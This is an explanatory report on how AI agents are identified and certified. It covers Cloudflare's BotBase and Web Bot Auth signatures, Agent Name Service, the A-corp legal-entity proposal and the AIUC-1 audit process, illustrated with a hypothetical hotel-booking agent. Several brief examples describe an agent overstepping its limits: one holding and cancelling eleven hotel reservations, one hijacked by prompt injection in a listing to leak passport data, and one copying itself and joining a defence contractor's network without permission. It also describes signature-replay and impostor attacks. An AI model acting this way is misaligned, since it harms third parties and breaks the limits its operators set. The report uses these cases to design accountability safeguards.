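# Certification schemes for AI agents: operator verification, renewal, revocation and whether certificates predict conduct

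## What does a certificate for an AI agent claim?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with limited human direction. Several organisations now vouch for agents to the people and businesses that deal with them. Some keep a registry that lists agents with their operators and current status. Others issue credentials that confirm where an agent comes from, and a few test agents and award a seal to those that pass. Organisations of all three kinds use words like "verified", "trusted" and "certified", although they vouch for quite different things.

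### The parties

Suppose a six-person company called Roomwren runs an agent that books hotel rooms. Roomwren rents the agent's AI model from a large AI company, the developer, and adds its own instructions, a connection to hotel websites and a payment tool. Roomwren is the operator, which means it runs the agent and is responsible for it. A traveller who asks the agent for two nights in Lisbon at under €150 a night is the user.

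A hotel in Lisbon that receives the agent's request is a relying party, meaning anyone who decides how to treat an agent based partly on its certificate. Other relying parties include the insurer that prices Roomwren's liability, a firm that wants to buy the service for its travelling staff, and the court that hears the case if a booking goes badly wrong. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a proposal for documenting how far banks can rely on their agents, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) add boards, risk committees and bank examiners. They argue that all of these currently depend on the deploying institution's judgment and its description of itself.

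Roomwren applies to a certifier, the body that issues the certificate, so that the hotel doesn't have to rely on Roomwren's own assurances. An auditor, often a separate firm, examines the evidence the certifier uses to make its decision. An accreditation body may also confirm that the certifier or auditor is competent and independent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has published rules that accreditors can use to check bodies that audit and certify companies' management of AI. A new scheme for agents is not required to have an accreditor, and one firm can fill several of these roles.

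### Three claims in one word

If the Roomwren agent presents a certificate, the hotel could take it to mean that Roomwren sent the request, that the agent is authorised to book for this traveller, or that the agent behaves acceptably. These are separate claims, and evidence for one provides very little support for the others.

In cryptography, a certificate supports only the claim about who sent the request. It is a small file in which a trusted body, called a certificate authority, states that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. Roomwren keeps the matching private key secret and signs its requests with it. The hotel checks the signature against the public key and learns that the request came from someone who holds Roomwren's private key. The file contains no information about the agent's instructions, testing or record. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent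 Name Service v2 (ANS)* that the most common kind of web certificate proves only control of a domain name, so a fraudster with a look-alike address can hold a valid one.

The traveller's permission needs a different sort of proof. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents today often impersonate their users. The agent uses a browser as though it were the traveller, and the hotel cannot tell the difference. The paper recommends delegation instead, in which the agent presents an access token (a digital pass) that names both the person who gave the authority and the agent that holds it. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a related tool for payments, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. A mandate for a €280 booking in Lisbon should therefore be useless for a €900 one in Porto.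 The same paper mentions Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants and so mainly addresses identity rather than permission.

The hotel may also know the operator well but know nothing about the traveller. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, uses the label "intermediary" in its *Verified bots* documentation for a service like Roomwren's, which many different people can direct. A website may trust the company behind such a service without trusting everyone who uses it.

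Claims about conduct are the hardest to define, because "behaves acceptably" means very little until someone specifies the agent, the job and the limits. Hsu and colleagues want the operator to state how much the agent does without human approval, the setting it works in, the classes of action it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. Roomwren might state that its agent books rooms at European hotels, pays only after the traveller has approved the price, cannot alter existing bookings, and cannot spend more than €1,000 because the payment tool blocks larger sums. An examiner can test each part of that claim and could find any of them false. The claim lapses as soon as the agent works outside the stated limits.

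They propose to assess the agent as deployed, with its model version, tools and access rights, rather than the product in general. A copy of Roomwren's software that can only read test data is a much smaller risk than the copy that holds live payment credentials. A certificate's scope is the exact agent, model version, tools, data and uses that it covers.

The field's vocabulary does not clearly distinguish these claims. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use without taking the issuer's word for it, and its examples include an agent's model version, permissions and guardrails. A hotel told that an agent has an "attestation" still has to find out what the attestation covers.

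An agent can do harm even when its identity and permission are both in order. For example, the traveller might ask for the best price, and the Roomwren agent might reserve refundable rooms at eleven hotels, watch prices for a week, and cancel ten of the reservations an hour before the deadline. Every request would carry a valid signature, and the traveller did ask for a room, but ten hotels would have turned other guests away for nothing. An attacker could also use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in the text of a hotel listing that the agent treats as a command. The agent might then send the traveller's passport details to a stranger in a correctly signed message.

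Verifying identity is still useful in such a case because the ten hotels then know whom to bill and whom to block. A certificate about conduct also depends on it. If a hotel cannot tell Roomwren's agent from an impostor, it does not know whether the certificate applies to the request it received.

### Four kinds of scheme

Existing schemes fall into four rough groups according to what they vouch for. (Exams that certify people in AI skills are a different business altogether.)

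Access registries help websites decide which automated visitors to let in. Cloudflare's *BotBase* is a directory of all the bots and agents known to the company, some of which have a status called Verified. To be Verified, a bot must identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. This means that it obeys site owners' instructions for crawlers, keeps its request rate reasonable, and has no observed record of attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes. The status therefore carries a claim about conduct, but only about how the bot treats websites, so the agent that held eleven rooms could well qualify. Laxman stresses in Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* that each site owner still decides what to admit.

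Naming and identity registries give an agent a name that others can check. Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open specification that ties each version of an agent to an internet domain name. When the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced its intent to launch the service, it promised a way to verify an agent's permissions and whether its code remains unchanged. The technical draft by Courtney and colleagues supports less than that. Under their design, a registry identifies an agent but does not evaluate whether it is well governed or well behaved. Its records prove which version an operator declared and when, but proving what code is actually running is left to future work. The project's own website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, likewise leaves it to applications to decide what an agent may do. Constantin (2026), in *Vint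 Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reported on DNSid, a competing proposal to build lasting agent identities on domain names.

Conduct certification covers the agent itself. The main example is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures agents. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, from security and data privacy to harm to society. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes it as an assessment of specific agent deployments. Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, so it has an interest in the scheme's success. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit.

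Management-system certification applies to an organisation. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures that govern an organisation's use of AI. Roomwren could earn this certificate without anyone having observed its agent booking a room.

| Kind of scheme | Example | What the hotel can infer about Roomwren | What stays open |
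|---|---|---|---|
| Access registry | Verified status in BotBase | The request comes from Roomwren's service, which has no observed record of abusing websites | How the agent treats travellers, and whether it means to keep its bookings |
| Naming registry | Agent Name Service | The agent belongs to whoever controls Roomwren's domain | Whether the running code matches the declared version, and how it behaves |
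| Conduct certification | AIUC-1 | The agent met a list of controls when the auditor examined it | Whether the agent has changed since, and whether the tests covered this kind of booking |
| Management-system certification | ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has procedures for governing AI | How any particular agent behaves |

These distinctions get lost in practice. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit, agreed to display the AIUC-1 mark in its public STAR registry, which already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A buyer can therefore find a mark for an agent and a mark for a company side by side in one entry. The announcement itself blurs the two by referring to "AIUC-1 certified organizations", a phrase that would fit a company with one certified agent and nine uncertified ones.

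No settled international scheme defines what a certificate for an AI agent claims. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, with a first meeting planned for Paris in November. The first of its intended outputs is common terminology, which suggests how early the work is. Constantin (2026) explained in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that the ITU uses focus groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists. The group starts from the view that "identity alone is insufficient" and that the harder question is under what conditions others should trust an agent to act.

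### Why anyone wants a certificate

The economic case for certificates goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market where owners know whether their cars are good but buyers cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and reduces what buyers will pay even further.

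In his numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at three quarters of *p*, which is less than the price. Raising the price above 2 brings out no better cars. No sale takes place at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

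The hotel in Lisbon is in a position similar to the buyer's, because it cannot tell careful agents from careless ones. If it has had enough trouble, it will block them all or make every agent's user telephone to confirm, and Roomwren will gain nothing from the money it spent on testing. Akerlof listed the institutions that arise to deal with hidden quality: guarantees, brand names, chains, licences and certificates. A six-person company has almost no brand, and its guarantee is worth only as much as it could afford to pay out, but a certificate lets it rely on the certifier's reputation.

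Unlike a used car's owner, who knows what is wrong with the car, Roomwren may not know what its agent will do. Hsu and colleagues observe that even the teams that deploy agents do not always fully measure the agents' reach. Both the operator and the hotel can therefore learn something new from a serious examination. They learn nothing from a superficial one, and an easily obtained seal may appeal most to the operators with the most to hide, a form of what economists call adverse selection.

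The hotel is justified in relying on a certificate only if the scheme behind it gets four things right: identity, examination, upkeep and independence. The hotel must be able to connect the certificate to the agent making the request. Someone must have examined the agent for the behaviour the hotel cares about, which here includes mass reservations but probably not writing quality. The certificate must also stay accurate as the agent changes. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model, while its cryptographic certificate stays valid. Roomwren could end up in the same position without doing anything, if the developer replaces the model that Roomwren rents.

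Independence is hard to ensure because Roomwren will normally choose and pay its examiners. The certifier may also have other business at stake. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the AIUC-1 framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

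## How does a registry establish who operates an agent?

Suppose a hotel in Lisbon receives a request for two nights under the name of a booking agent run by the company Roomwren. Anyone could have typed that name, so the hotel can apply what it knows about Roomwren only if it has evidence that Roomwren sent the request. The available evidence ranges from a name alone to a check that the company legally exists. Most registries that now list agents verify only a domain name, which doesn't by itself identify a person the hotel could bill or sue.

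### Names, addresses and reverse DNS

A self-declared name is the weakest evidence of who operates an agent. Web requests usually carry a line of text called the user-agent, in which the sending software names itself. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that anyone can copy this line. The name is therefore useful only when the sender is honest. An agent that drives a Chromium browser may also identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even though its operator wants websites to be able to distinguish its traffic.

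A published address list is harder to fake. Roomwren publishes the IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) from which its agent works, and the hotel checks whether the request came from one of them. But Roomwren rents its servers, so the cloud company owns the addresses and may give them to another customer next month. Meunier and Major describe how the cloud company publishes an address as its own and the agent's operator then publishes it again, with little to connect the second list to the firm renting the machine. Roomwren could buy a block of addresses, but that is slow and expensive, and the block might come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. The list can also mislead if other services use the listed addresses or an attacker takes them over, and Cloudflare counts either as a breach of its bot policy.

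Reverse DNS finds the domain name for an IP address, the opposite of a normal domain name system (DNS) lookup. The hotel looks up the address that sent the request and gets a name, perhaps one ending in Roomwren's domain. Whoever controls the address can set that record to any name, so the hotel then looks up the name and checks that it leads back to the same address. If it does, the holder of the address and the holder of the domain agree about the connection. This check has much the same weakness as a list, in that it still passes if an intruder takes over Roomwren's server or another customer shares its address.

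Address lists and reverse DNS identify a machine, but the hotel wants to know who sent a particular message. Roomwren could agree on a secret password with each hotel, but it would need a separate arrangement with every website its agent might visit. A digital signature avoids both problems because it is sent with the request, works from any address, and requires no earlier contact between the two sides.

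### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a method for signing automated web requests. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and the draft's two authors work for Cloudflare and Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been responsible for the draft since 1 September 2026. The draft may still change, but it builds on a general technique for signing web requests that is already a published standard.

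For Roomwren the process would go like this:

1. Roomwren generates a key pair. It keeps the private key on the servers that run its agent.
2. It puts the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own website. The file gives each key's type and value, can give start and end dates, and identifies each key by a code computed from the key itself.
3. When a traveller asks for a room in Lisbon, the agent prepares a request to the hotel's website and adds three headers (lines of information that accompany a web request). One gives the address of Roomwren's directory. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which the signature was created and expires, and the code of the key. The last holds the signature itself.
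4. The agent computes the signature with its private key. At a minimum the signature must cover the name of the hotel's website and the address of Roomwren's directory.
5. The hotel's website, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the directory over an encrypted connection unless it already holds a recent copy. It picks out the key with the matching code.
6. It checks that the signature has not expired, reassembles the signed parts from the request it received, and tests the signature against them with the public key. If anyone has altered a signed part on the way, the test fails.

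Expiry matters because a signature can be copied. In Meunier and Major's sample request, the signature lasts 11,111 seconds, a little over three hours, and they recommend a maximum of 24 hours. If the Roomwren agent requests the hotel's list of rooms at ten o'clock with a three-hour signature that covers only the minimum the draft requires, someone who finds the signature in a leaked server log at noon can attach it to a booking for eleven rooms, and it will pass the hotel's check. Roomwren can prevent this by also signing the type of request, the page it is for, and a digest of the booking form (a short code computed from its contents), and by setting the signature to expire after a few minutes. The draft makes all of these measures optional. Most automated traffic only fetches pages, and Meunier and Major did not want to force every agent to hold and process data it would otherwise send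 straight through.

A website can also attribute a request to the wrong operator. An impostor could publish its own key in its own directory, let the hotel's software store that key, and then send a request signed with the key but listing Roomwren's directory as its source. Software that stores keys without recording where it found them would attribute the request to Roomwren. Roomwren couldn't prevent this, because the software wouldn't consult its directory. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the key and the directory address as a pair.

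A check can fail without fraud. Meunier and Major want websites to separate requests with an invalid signature from requests whose signatures they cannot verify, for example because Roomwren's directory is offline. They add that an unsigned request gives no evidence about its sender. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) describes a procedure that first checks whether Cloudflare already knows the key. If any step fails, Cloudflare falls back on its older methods of identifying bots.

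If the checks succeed, the hotel knows that someone holding a key published at Roomwren's directory address signed those parts of the request. According to the draft, this establishes "nothing about who operates the Agent, whether the Agent is benign", or whether anyone authorised the request. A dishonest operator can also abandon its directory and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them across visits.

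The directory's fixed location adds proof that the operator controls the domain. An internet standard reserves that location for the domain's operator, so only someone who controls Roomwren's website should be able to put a file there. The draft also lets operators publish keys at other addresses. A site can use these keys to recognise an agent, limit its request rate or block it, but not to learn which domain is responsible for it, because a page on a shared host may belong to a tenant rather than the domain's operator.

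Domain control has its own weakness because domains change hands. Websites identify Roomwren's agent by its directory's address rather than its key, so Roomwren can replace its keys and still be recognised. But if Roomwren closes and lets its domain lapse, the next buyer can publish a new key at the old address. A hotel that trusted the old agent would then recognise the new owner's agent as the same one.

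### BotBase and its two bars

Cloudflare uses several of these checks to decide which bots and agents get Verified status in BotBase. Bots and agents must identify themselves honestly and must not abuse websites. An operator can meet the first requirement with a Web Bot Auth signature, with a published address list and a stable user-agent name, or with reverse DNS, so the strength of the evidence behind that status varies considerably.

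The submission form asks the operator who runs the bot, what the bot does, how it uses what it reads, and how it proves its identity. Roomwren would tick two of the eleven listed behaviours: "Agent", for visiting pages on behalf of a human, and "Transact", for checkouts and similar actions. The question about how the bot uses content has the same vocabulary that websites use to publish their preferences, so a hotel that permits search indexing but forbids AI training on its pages can compare its rule with the operator's declaration. At this stage, the answers are unverified claims by the operator. Cloudflare reserves the right to change a bot's category if its public documentation and observed behaviour don't match the form.

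Until August 2026, Cloudflare staff checked every submission by hand against an internal rubric. Annual submissions of new bots had grown about sevenfold since 2023, and on 28 August Cloudflare announced that it had automated the review. According to Laxman, the software checks whether the bot duplicates one already in the directory and whether its user-agent pattern is specific enough to avoid overlapping with another bot's. Most importantly, it tests the claimed proof of identity by fetching the address list, confirming the reverse DNS or validating the signature. A bot that passes can enter the directory right away, and the software sends doubtful cases to staff with the reason flagged.

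All of the announced checks concern the first bar. None of them tests whether the bot follows a site's instructions to crawlers or keeps to a reasonable request rate, and it is hard to see how they could, because a new bot may not have sent any traffic yet. The conduct bar also depends partly on Cloudflare having observed no abuse, and a new bot can meet that condition because Cloudflare has had little or no traffic to observe. Entry to the directory is separate from Verified status, and Laxman describes no automated test of conduct for either. Cloudflare can monitor bots afterwards across the many sites it protects and remove any that break the rules. The label is therefore better evidence of conduct for a bot with two years of traffic than for a new one, whose entry mainly shows that its proof of identity worked.

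The August changes may also keep identity records more accurate, because operators can now edit their submissions and read the reason for a rejection. Previously, an operator that moved its address list or switched to signatures had to submit a new entry, and could not easily find out why a submission had failed.

### Direct and intermediary operators

BotBase also labels each Verified bot by who can direct it. A "direct" bot has a single operator, who alone can send requests under its name. An "intermediary" bot is a service, like Roomwren's, that many people direct. In *The age of agents*, Lee contrasts GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, which does one repetitive job for OpenAI, with an agent that a user has asked to find the best deal on a return flight to New York.

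Cloudflare's label for a bot depends on who directs its traffic rather than on the technology it uses. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which inspects web pages for security problems, runs on Browser Rendering, a remote browser that Cloudflare also rents to customers. In 2025 the scanner qualified as a verified bot because one team directed all its traffic and gave it its own signature. Browser Rendering itself did not qualify, and Cloudflare placed it in a separate class of "signed agents" with ChatGPT agent and two other companies' remote browsers. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare moved signed agents under the Verified heading and relied on new labels to distinguish them from verified bots. A website that admits all Verified traffic may therefore admit many people about whom Cloudflare knows nothing.

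Suppose a thousand travellers use Roomwren and one of them pays with stolen cards. All their requests carry the same valid signature, so if the hotel can see only the signature, it must block every Roomwren customer or none. The hotel may have good reasons to trust Roomwren, which controls its software, spending limits and response to complaints, but Roomwren cannot control whether a traveller is honest. Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that would pass on information about the end user, so that a website could apply its rules to the person responsible. Until something like it is widespread, the hotel has to rely on Roomwren's screening of its customers, and the signature does not show how good that screening is.

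The operator is even harder to establish when a request passes through a longer chain of companies. Laxman describes a general AI assistant that fetches a page after someone types a question into another company's app, which uses the assistant behind the scenes. The assistant's operator runs the infrastructure, but the other company's app initiated the request. Web Bot Auth lets several parties sign one request. If Roomwren's agent worked through a rented browser, both could sign, and the browser's signature could cover the agent's. This would prove to the hotel that the browser forwarded a request carrying Roomwren's signature, but not that Roomwren had authorised the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave that kind of delegation to future specifications.

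### Agent Name Service and the IETF drafts

In the Agent Name Service (ANS), an agent's name consists of a version number followed by a domain name, so version 1.0.0 of Roomwren's agent would have a different name from version 1.1.0. In Courtney and colleagues' design, a registration authority first checks that the applicant controls the domain through ACME, an automated protocol that many websites already use to get their certificates. Typically, the authority gives the applicant a random value, which the applicant publishes on the website or in the domain's DNS records to prove control. The authority then issues two certificates.

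Registrations also go into a public log, which It's FOSS's *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS* describes as impossible to edit. If a careless or corrupt registration authority gave an impostor a certificate in Roomwren's name, Roomwren could find the entry in the log. The log helps detect impostors more than it prevents them, and only if someone checks it. A hotel that deals with a registered agent can check that the name belongs to a domain, that the registration is current, and that the agent holds the right key.

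The Linux Foundation (2026) formally welcomed the Agent Name Service project on 10 November 2026, with support from 11 organisations. The service's specifications are still drafts. It's FOSS expected the service to let people look up who operates an agent, but checking domain control alone cannot establish that.

Two other proposals at the IETF would go beyond domains in different ways. Both are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it.

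Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, argues that a domain makes a poor permanent identity because its owner only leases it. Drake would give each agent a meaningless code of twenty consonants that no registry may reassign. Stronger registrations would depend on hardware, such as a security chip in a computer or a physical security token, whose manufacturer vouches for it. At the top two tiers, each accepted device could support only one identity, so an operator that wanted ten thousand new identities would need ten thousand devices, whereas it can create software keys for almost nothing. Lower tiers cover cloud-based and ordinary software keys, and Drake does not claim that identities at those tiers are scarce.

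This would make it harder for a misbehaving agent to return under a new name, but it would not show who runs the agent. Drake's design allows an agent to have a human operator but does not require one, and its central record must not contain an operator's contact details. An April 2026 version had an optional field for the operator's email address, but in the current version, separate services may hold such information and link it to the code. A hotel could therefore recognize an agent from last year without knowing how to contact its operator.

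*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) starts from the operator instead. X.509 is the standard format for website certificates. Sharif would add fields for the organisation that owns the agent and is accountable for it, the platform that manages it, the actions it may take, how far it may delegate to other agents, and a trust level from 0 to 4. Roomwren's agent would need level 3 to pay for rooms. Level 4 would cover irreversible or high-impact actions, and a human would have to approve each one.

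The profile would give every certificate authority the same place to put the operator's name, but the name would be only as reliable as the authority's check on it. Even at level 2, which Sharif calls "Verified", the extra checks may include validating the owner but are not required to. Sharif also combines identity and permission in one certificate. This is convenient, but a hotel could mistake a high trust level for evidence of good behaviour, when the level describes how much authority the agent has.

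### From a domain to an accountable person

Even after the hotel has confirmed that the agent which abandoned ten reservations belongs to Roomwren's domain, it may not know whom to pursue for the money it is owed. The domain's registration may show only a privacy service. The website may name a company, but anyone can put a company's name on a website. A fraudster with a look-alike domain could also publish a valid key directory there and pass every technical check described so far.

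Websites have for years been able to identify their operators with certificates that name a legal entity. An ordinary certificate proves only control of a domain, but before issuing an organisation-validated one, the certificate authority also confirms from official or other reliable records that the named organisation exists. Extended validation adds stricter checks on the organisation's registration, its place of business and the applicant's authority to act for it. Browsers used to show the company's name beside the web address for sites with extended validation.

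Extended-validation certificates have a discouraging record. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained one of these certificates for it, although the payments company Stripe was a separate corporation in another state. The certificate was accurate, because Carroll's company did exist, but a visitor who saw the name in the browser would have thought the site belonged to the payments company. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar. Chrome's security team had concluded from its own research and earlier studies that displaying the name there did not protect users as intended.

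This evidence is about human visitors to websites, and part of it may not apply to agents. People failed to notice a name, or noticed it and assumed too much. The hotel's software could check a company's registration number and country every time. But it would still need the correct number for the intended Roomwren, and it would have that only if someone had already matched the number to the right company.

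Shell companies are a more serious problem, because an accurate registration number may belong to a company with no assets or identifiable owner. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that many US states do not require a limited liability company to disclose its owners. In Wyoming the founding document needs only the company's name and the details of its registered agent, a person or firm that receives legal papers on its behalf. Since March 2025 the US Treasury has also exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal government. A certifier could therefore confirm that the company behind an agent exists and is in good standing, but the hotel might still find nobody to hold responsible and no money to recover.

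### A legal entity for each agent

Arbel and colleagues propose closing this gap with a new kind of legal entity. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action by an AI to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with coherent goals. The hotel's immediate problem is thin identity, which is easily lost. In their opening example, a household asks an AI assistant to improve its internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from several other companies, and the household's network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody admits to running the AI that approved the connection.

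One proposal is the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. Each A-corp would be identified by a unique string of letters and digits, because ordinary company names are easy to confuse.

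A national registry would store the public keys of every A-corp. If Roomwren put its booking agent into an A-corp, the agent would sign each booking with a key that the hotel could check against the registry in a fraction of a second. The registry could also list limits, so a €5,000 booking would fail if the key's limit was €1,000. The agent could pass narrower permissions to other AI systems, each with its own token, and investigators could later trace an action back through the tokens to the A-corp. Any action taken with valid credentials would legally be the A-corp's own, so Roomwren's A-corp could not refuse to pay for eleven rooms by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions.

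The proposal deals well with unclear authority and anonymous companies but is less convincing on compensation. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owners would normally lose only what they had put into the A-corp. They argue that existing doctrines already let courts hold owners liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm, and they are open to stricter rules if experience shows the need. An A-corp with €200 in its account would nevertheless be fully identified and unable to compensate the hotel. The registry would also have to check that the named owner was not standing in for somebody else, an old problem in company law that cryptography does not solve.

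Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle cannot ask for credentials first, some agents will present false ones, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AI agents that take economically significant actions to register, and require businesses and platforms to check that they have. Businesses that fail to verify an agent could share liability, and unregistered agents could be excluded from the legitimate financial system. Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws recognising organisations that run through software, which Arbel and colleagues see as some groundwork, but the A-corp itself is only a proposal.

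### What strict identity checks cost

Stronger proof of identity usually requires someone to collect more information. Arbel and colleagues compare their system to a credit card, where the merchant sees that the card is valid, while the bank knows whose it is and discloses the name only under legal process. The hotel would normally learn only the A-corp's number. This protects the owner's privacy from hotels, but it creates a large and sensitive set of records linking people to everything their agents do. Meunier and Major advise operators to tie keys to a company or a role, because a key tied to an individual makes that person easy to track. This advice is hard to follow for someone who works alone under their own name. Drake protects operators better by leaving their details out of the central record, but an injured party then can't use the record to find them.

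Verification may burden small operators more than large ones, although evidence about agents is lacking and the effect depends heavily on the method. Signatures probably help small operators, because a company that cannot afford its own block of IP addresses can generate a key for free and sign requests with free software from Cloudflare. Requiring proof of a legal entity burdens them with fees, paperwork and perhaps the need for a lawyer. Neither method suits open-source agents well. The payments company Block, for example, designed its agent Goose to run on people's own computers. If each of those people counts as an operator, a hobbyist might have to form a company to book a train ticket. If Block vouches for all of them, it takes responsibility for software it does not run.

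Cloudflare already has a gatekeeper's power over bots, although each website formally makes its own choice and Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature gives no grounds for treating a request differently. In 2025 Cloudflare promised to give priority to bot applications with well-formed signatures, and Laxman writes that Verified status "increasingly determines" how easily sites across Cloudflare's network can allow a bot. Cloudflare also helped to write the signing protocol, runs the directory, reviews the applicants and filters the traffic. None of this shows that it has treated anyone unfairly, but Roomwren would have few alternatives if Cloudflare turned it down. Roomwren can now see the reason for a rejection and resubmit, though Laxman mentions no appeal to an outside body.

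Drake's registry would concentrate power too, because it needs a single registry operator to stop one device from obtaining identities in several places. As a safeguard, Drake would keep a copy of the registry's data in escrow so that a governing authority could replace the operator. A legal mandate would make the operator's decisions matter more, since an unregistered agent could lose access to banks and payment networks as well as websites.

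Arbel and colleagues also consider a lighter version that would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, much as banks must check their customers more carefully than coffee shops do. That seems the better place to start. For a €280 booking, a hotel may need no more proof of identity than a verified domain and a payment that clears, and a deposit would protect it better than knowing who owns Roomwren. The operator's identity matters more when an agent moves clients' savings between accounts, because the money may be gone by the time anyone asks who runs it.

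## What is examined before a conduct certificate is issued?

Suppose Roomwren wants to show hotels how its booking agent behaves as well as who runs it. It could apply for AIUC-1, which combines two examinations. An outside auditor reviews Roomwren's policies, settings and records, and AIUC, the startup behind the standard, tries to make the agent misbehave. Only the second examination observes the agent under pressure, and an applicant can meet a fair number of the requirements with documents alone.

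### From application to decision

The process starts with scoping, or choosing which agent the examiners will assess. Schellman reports that a company with several agents typically begins with the riskiest, meaning the one that has the most autonomy, has access to the most sensitive data or would do the most damage if it failed. Roomwren would start with its booking agent, which handles passports and payments, rather than the chatbot that answers questions about its prices. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor, also uses this stage to review the system's architecture and agree what evidence the applicant must produce.

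AIUC's staff then carry out a gap assessment, collecting the applicant's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures and looking for what is missing. They might find that Roomwren has no plan for a leak of passport numbers, and that its payment tool keeps no record of the charges it refuses. AIUC then helps the applicant close the gaps by updating policies, changing working practices or altering the software. Once Roomwren has fixed these problems, AIUC runs the technical tests. Finally, the auditor carries out a full audit to determine whether the evidence conforms to the standard. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations.

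AIUC, rather than the auditor, decides whether to issue the certificate after reviewing the assessment materials, according to its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system). AIUC therefore helps the applicant prepare, tests the result and decides whether it is good enough. Schellman stresses that it only assesses and gives no advice. The auditor's role may vary by firm. Sensiba describes applicants working with their auditor throughout, including to identify gaps, while BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* limits BSI's role to auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

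Several companies announced certificates in 2026. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026) reports the certification of UiPath, an automation company, and Fieldguide (2026) announced a certificate for its audit and advisory agents. KPMG (2026) followed in August with one for aIQ Capture, a platform it developed itself, and in November Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reported the certification of a financial operations platform. Each company said it was the first of its kind to qualify. All four products are for business use, and the certificates were meant to reassure their buyers, whose position differs from that of a hotel dealing with a traveller's personal agent.

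### The six domains

The AIUC-1 release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in force across six domains. The table lists one requirement from each domain, with an example of evidence Roomwren might offer.

| Domain | Example requirement | What Roomwren might show |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limit the agent's access to data according to task, role and context | Settings that let the agent open only the current traveller's record |
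| Security | Prevent the agent from acting beyond its authorised privileges | Network rules that connect it only to approved hotel and payment services |
| Safety | Have outside experts test for out-of-scope outputs at least every three months | Results of a test in which examiners asked the agent for medical advice |
| Reliability | Restrict unsafe tool calls | The €1,000 cap in the payment tool and a log of every call |
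| Accountability | Keep a plan for security breaches, with a responsible person for each task | A plan that names who shuts the agent down and who tells travellers |
| Society | Guard against catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons | The model developer's own test results |

Most of the standard's requirements separate what an operator should do from what it may do. For tool calls, the operator should restrict the agent to approved functions, cap its transactions and log what it does. It may also require human approval for sensitive operations. Roomwren's €1,000 cap is therefore part of the core of the standard, but its promise that the traveller approves the price before payment is optional. According to AIUC, the requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let users intervene are also optional. A hotel therefore cannot assume from the certificate alone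 that a person can stop the agent halfway through a transaction.

The requirements also focus more on harm to an operator's customers than on harm to the third parties its agent deals with. The failure plans, for example, cover harmful outputs that cause "significant customer harm" and hallucinations (false statements made up by the AI model) that cost customers substantial sums. If Roomwren's agent reserves rooms at eleven hotels and later cancels ten, its customer loses nothing, even if the hotels lose business. The cap on transactions might prevent this, depending on where Roomwren sets it, because the standard requires limits but doesn't specify their size.

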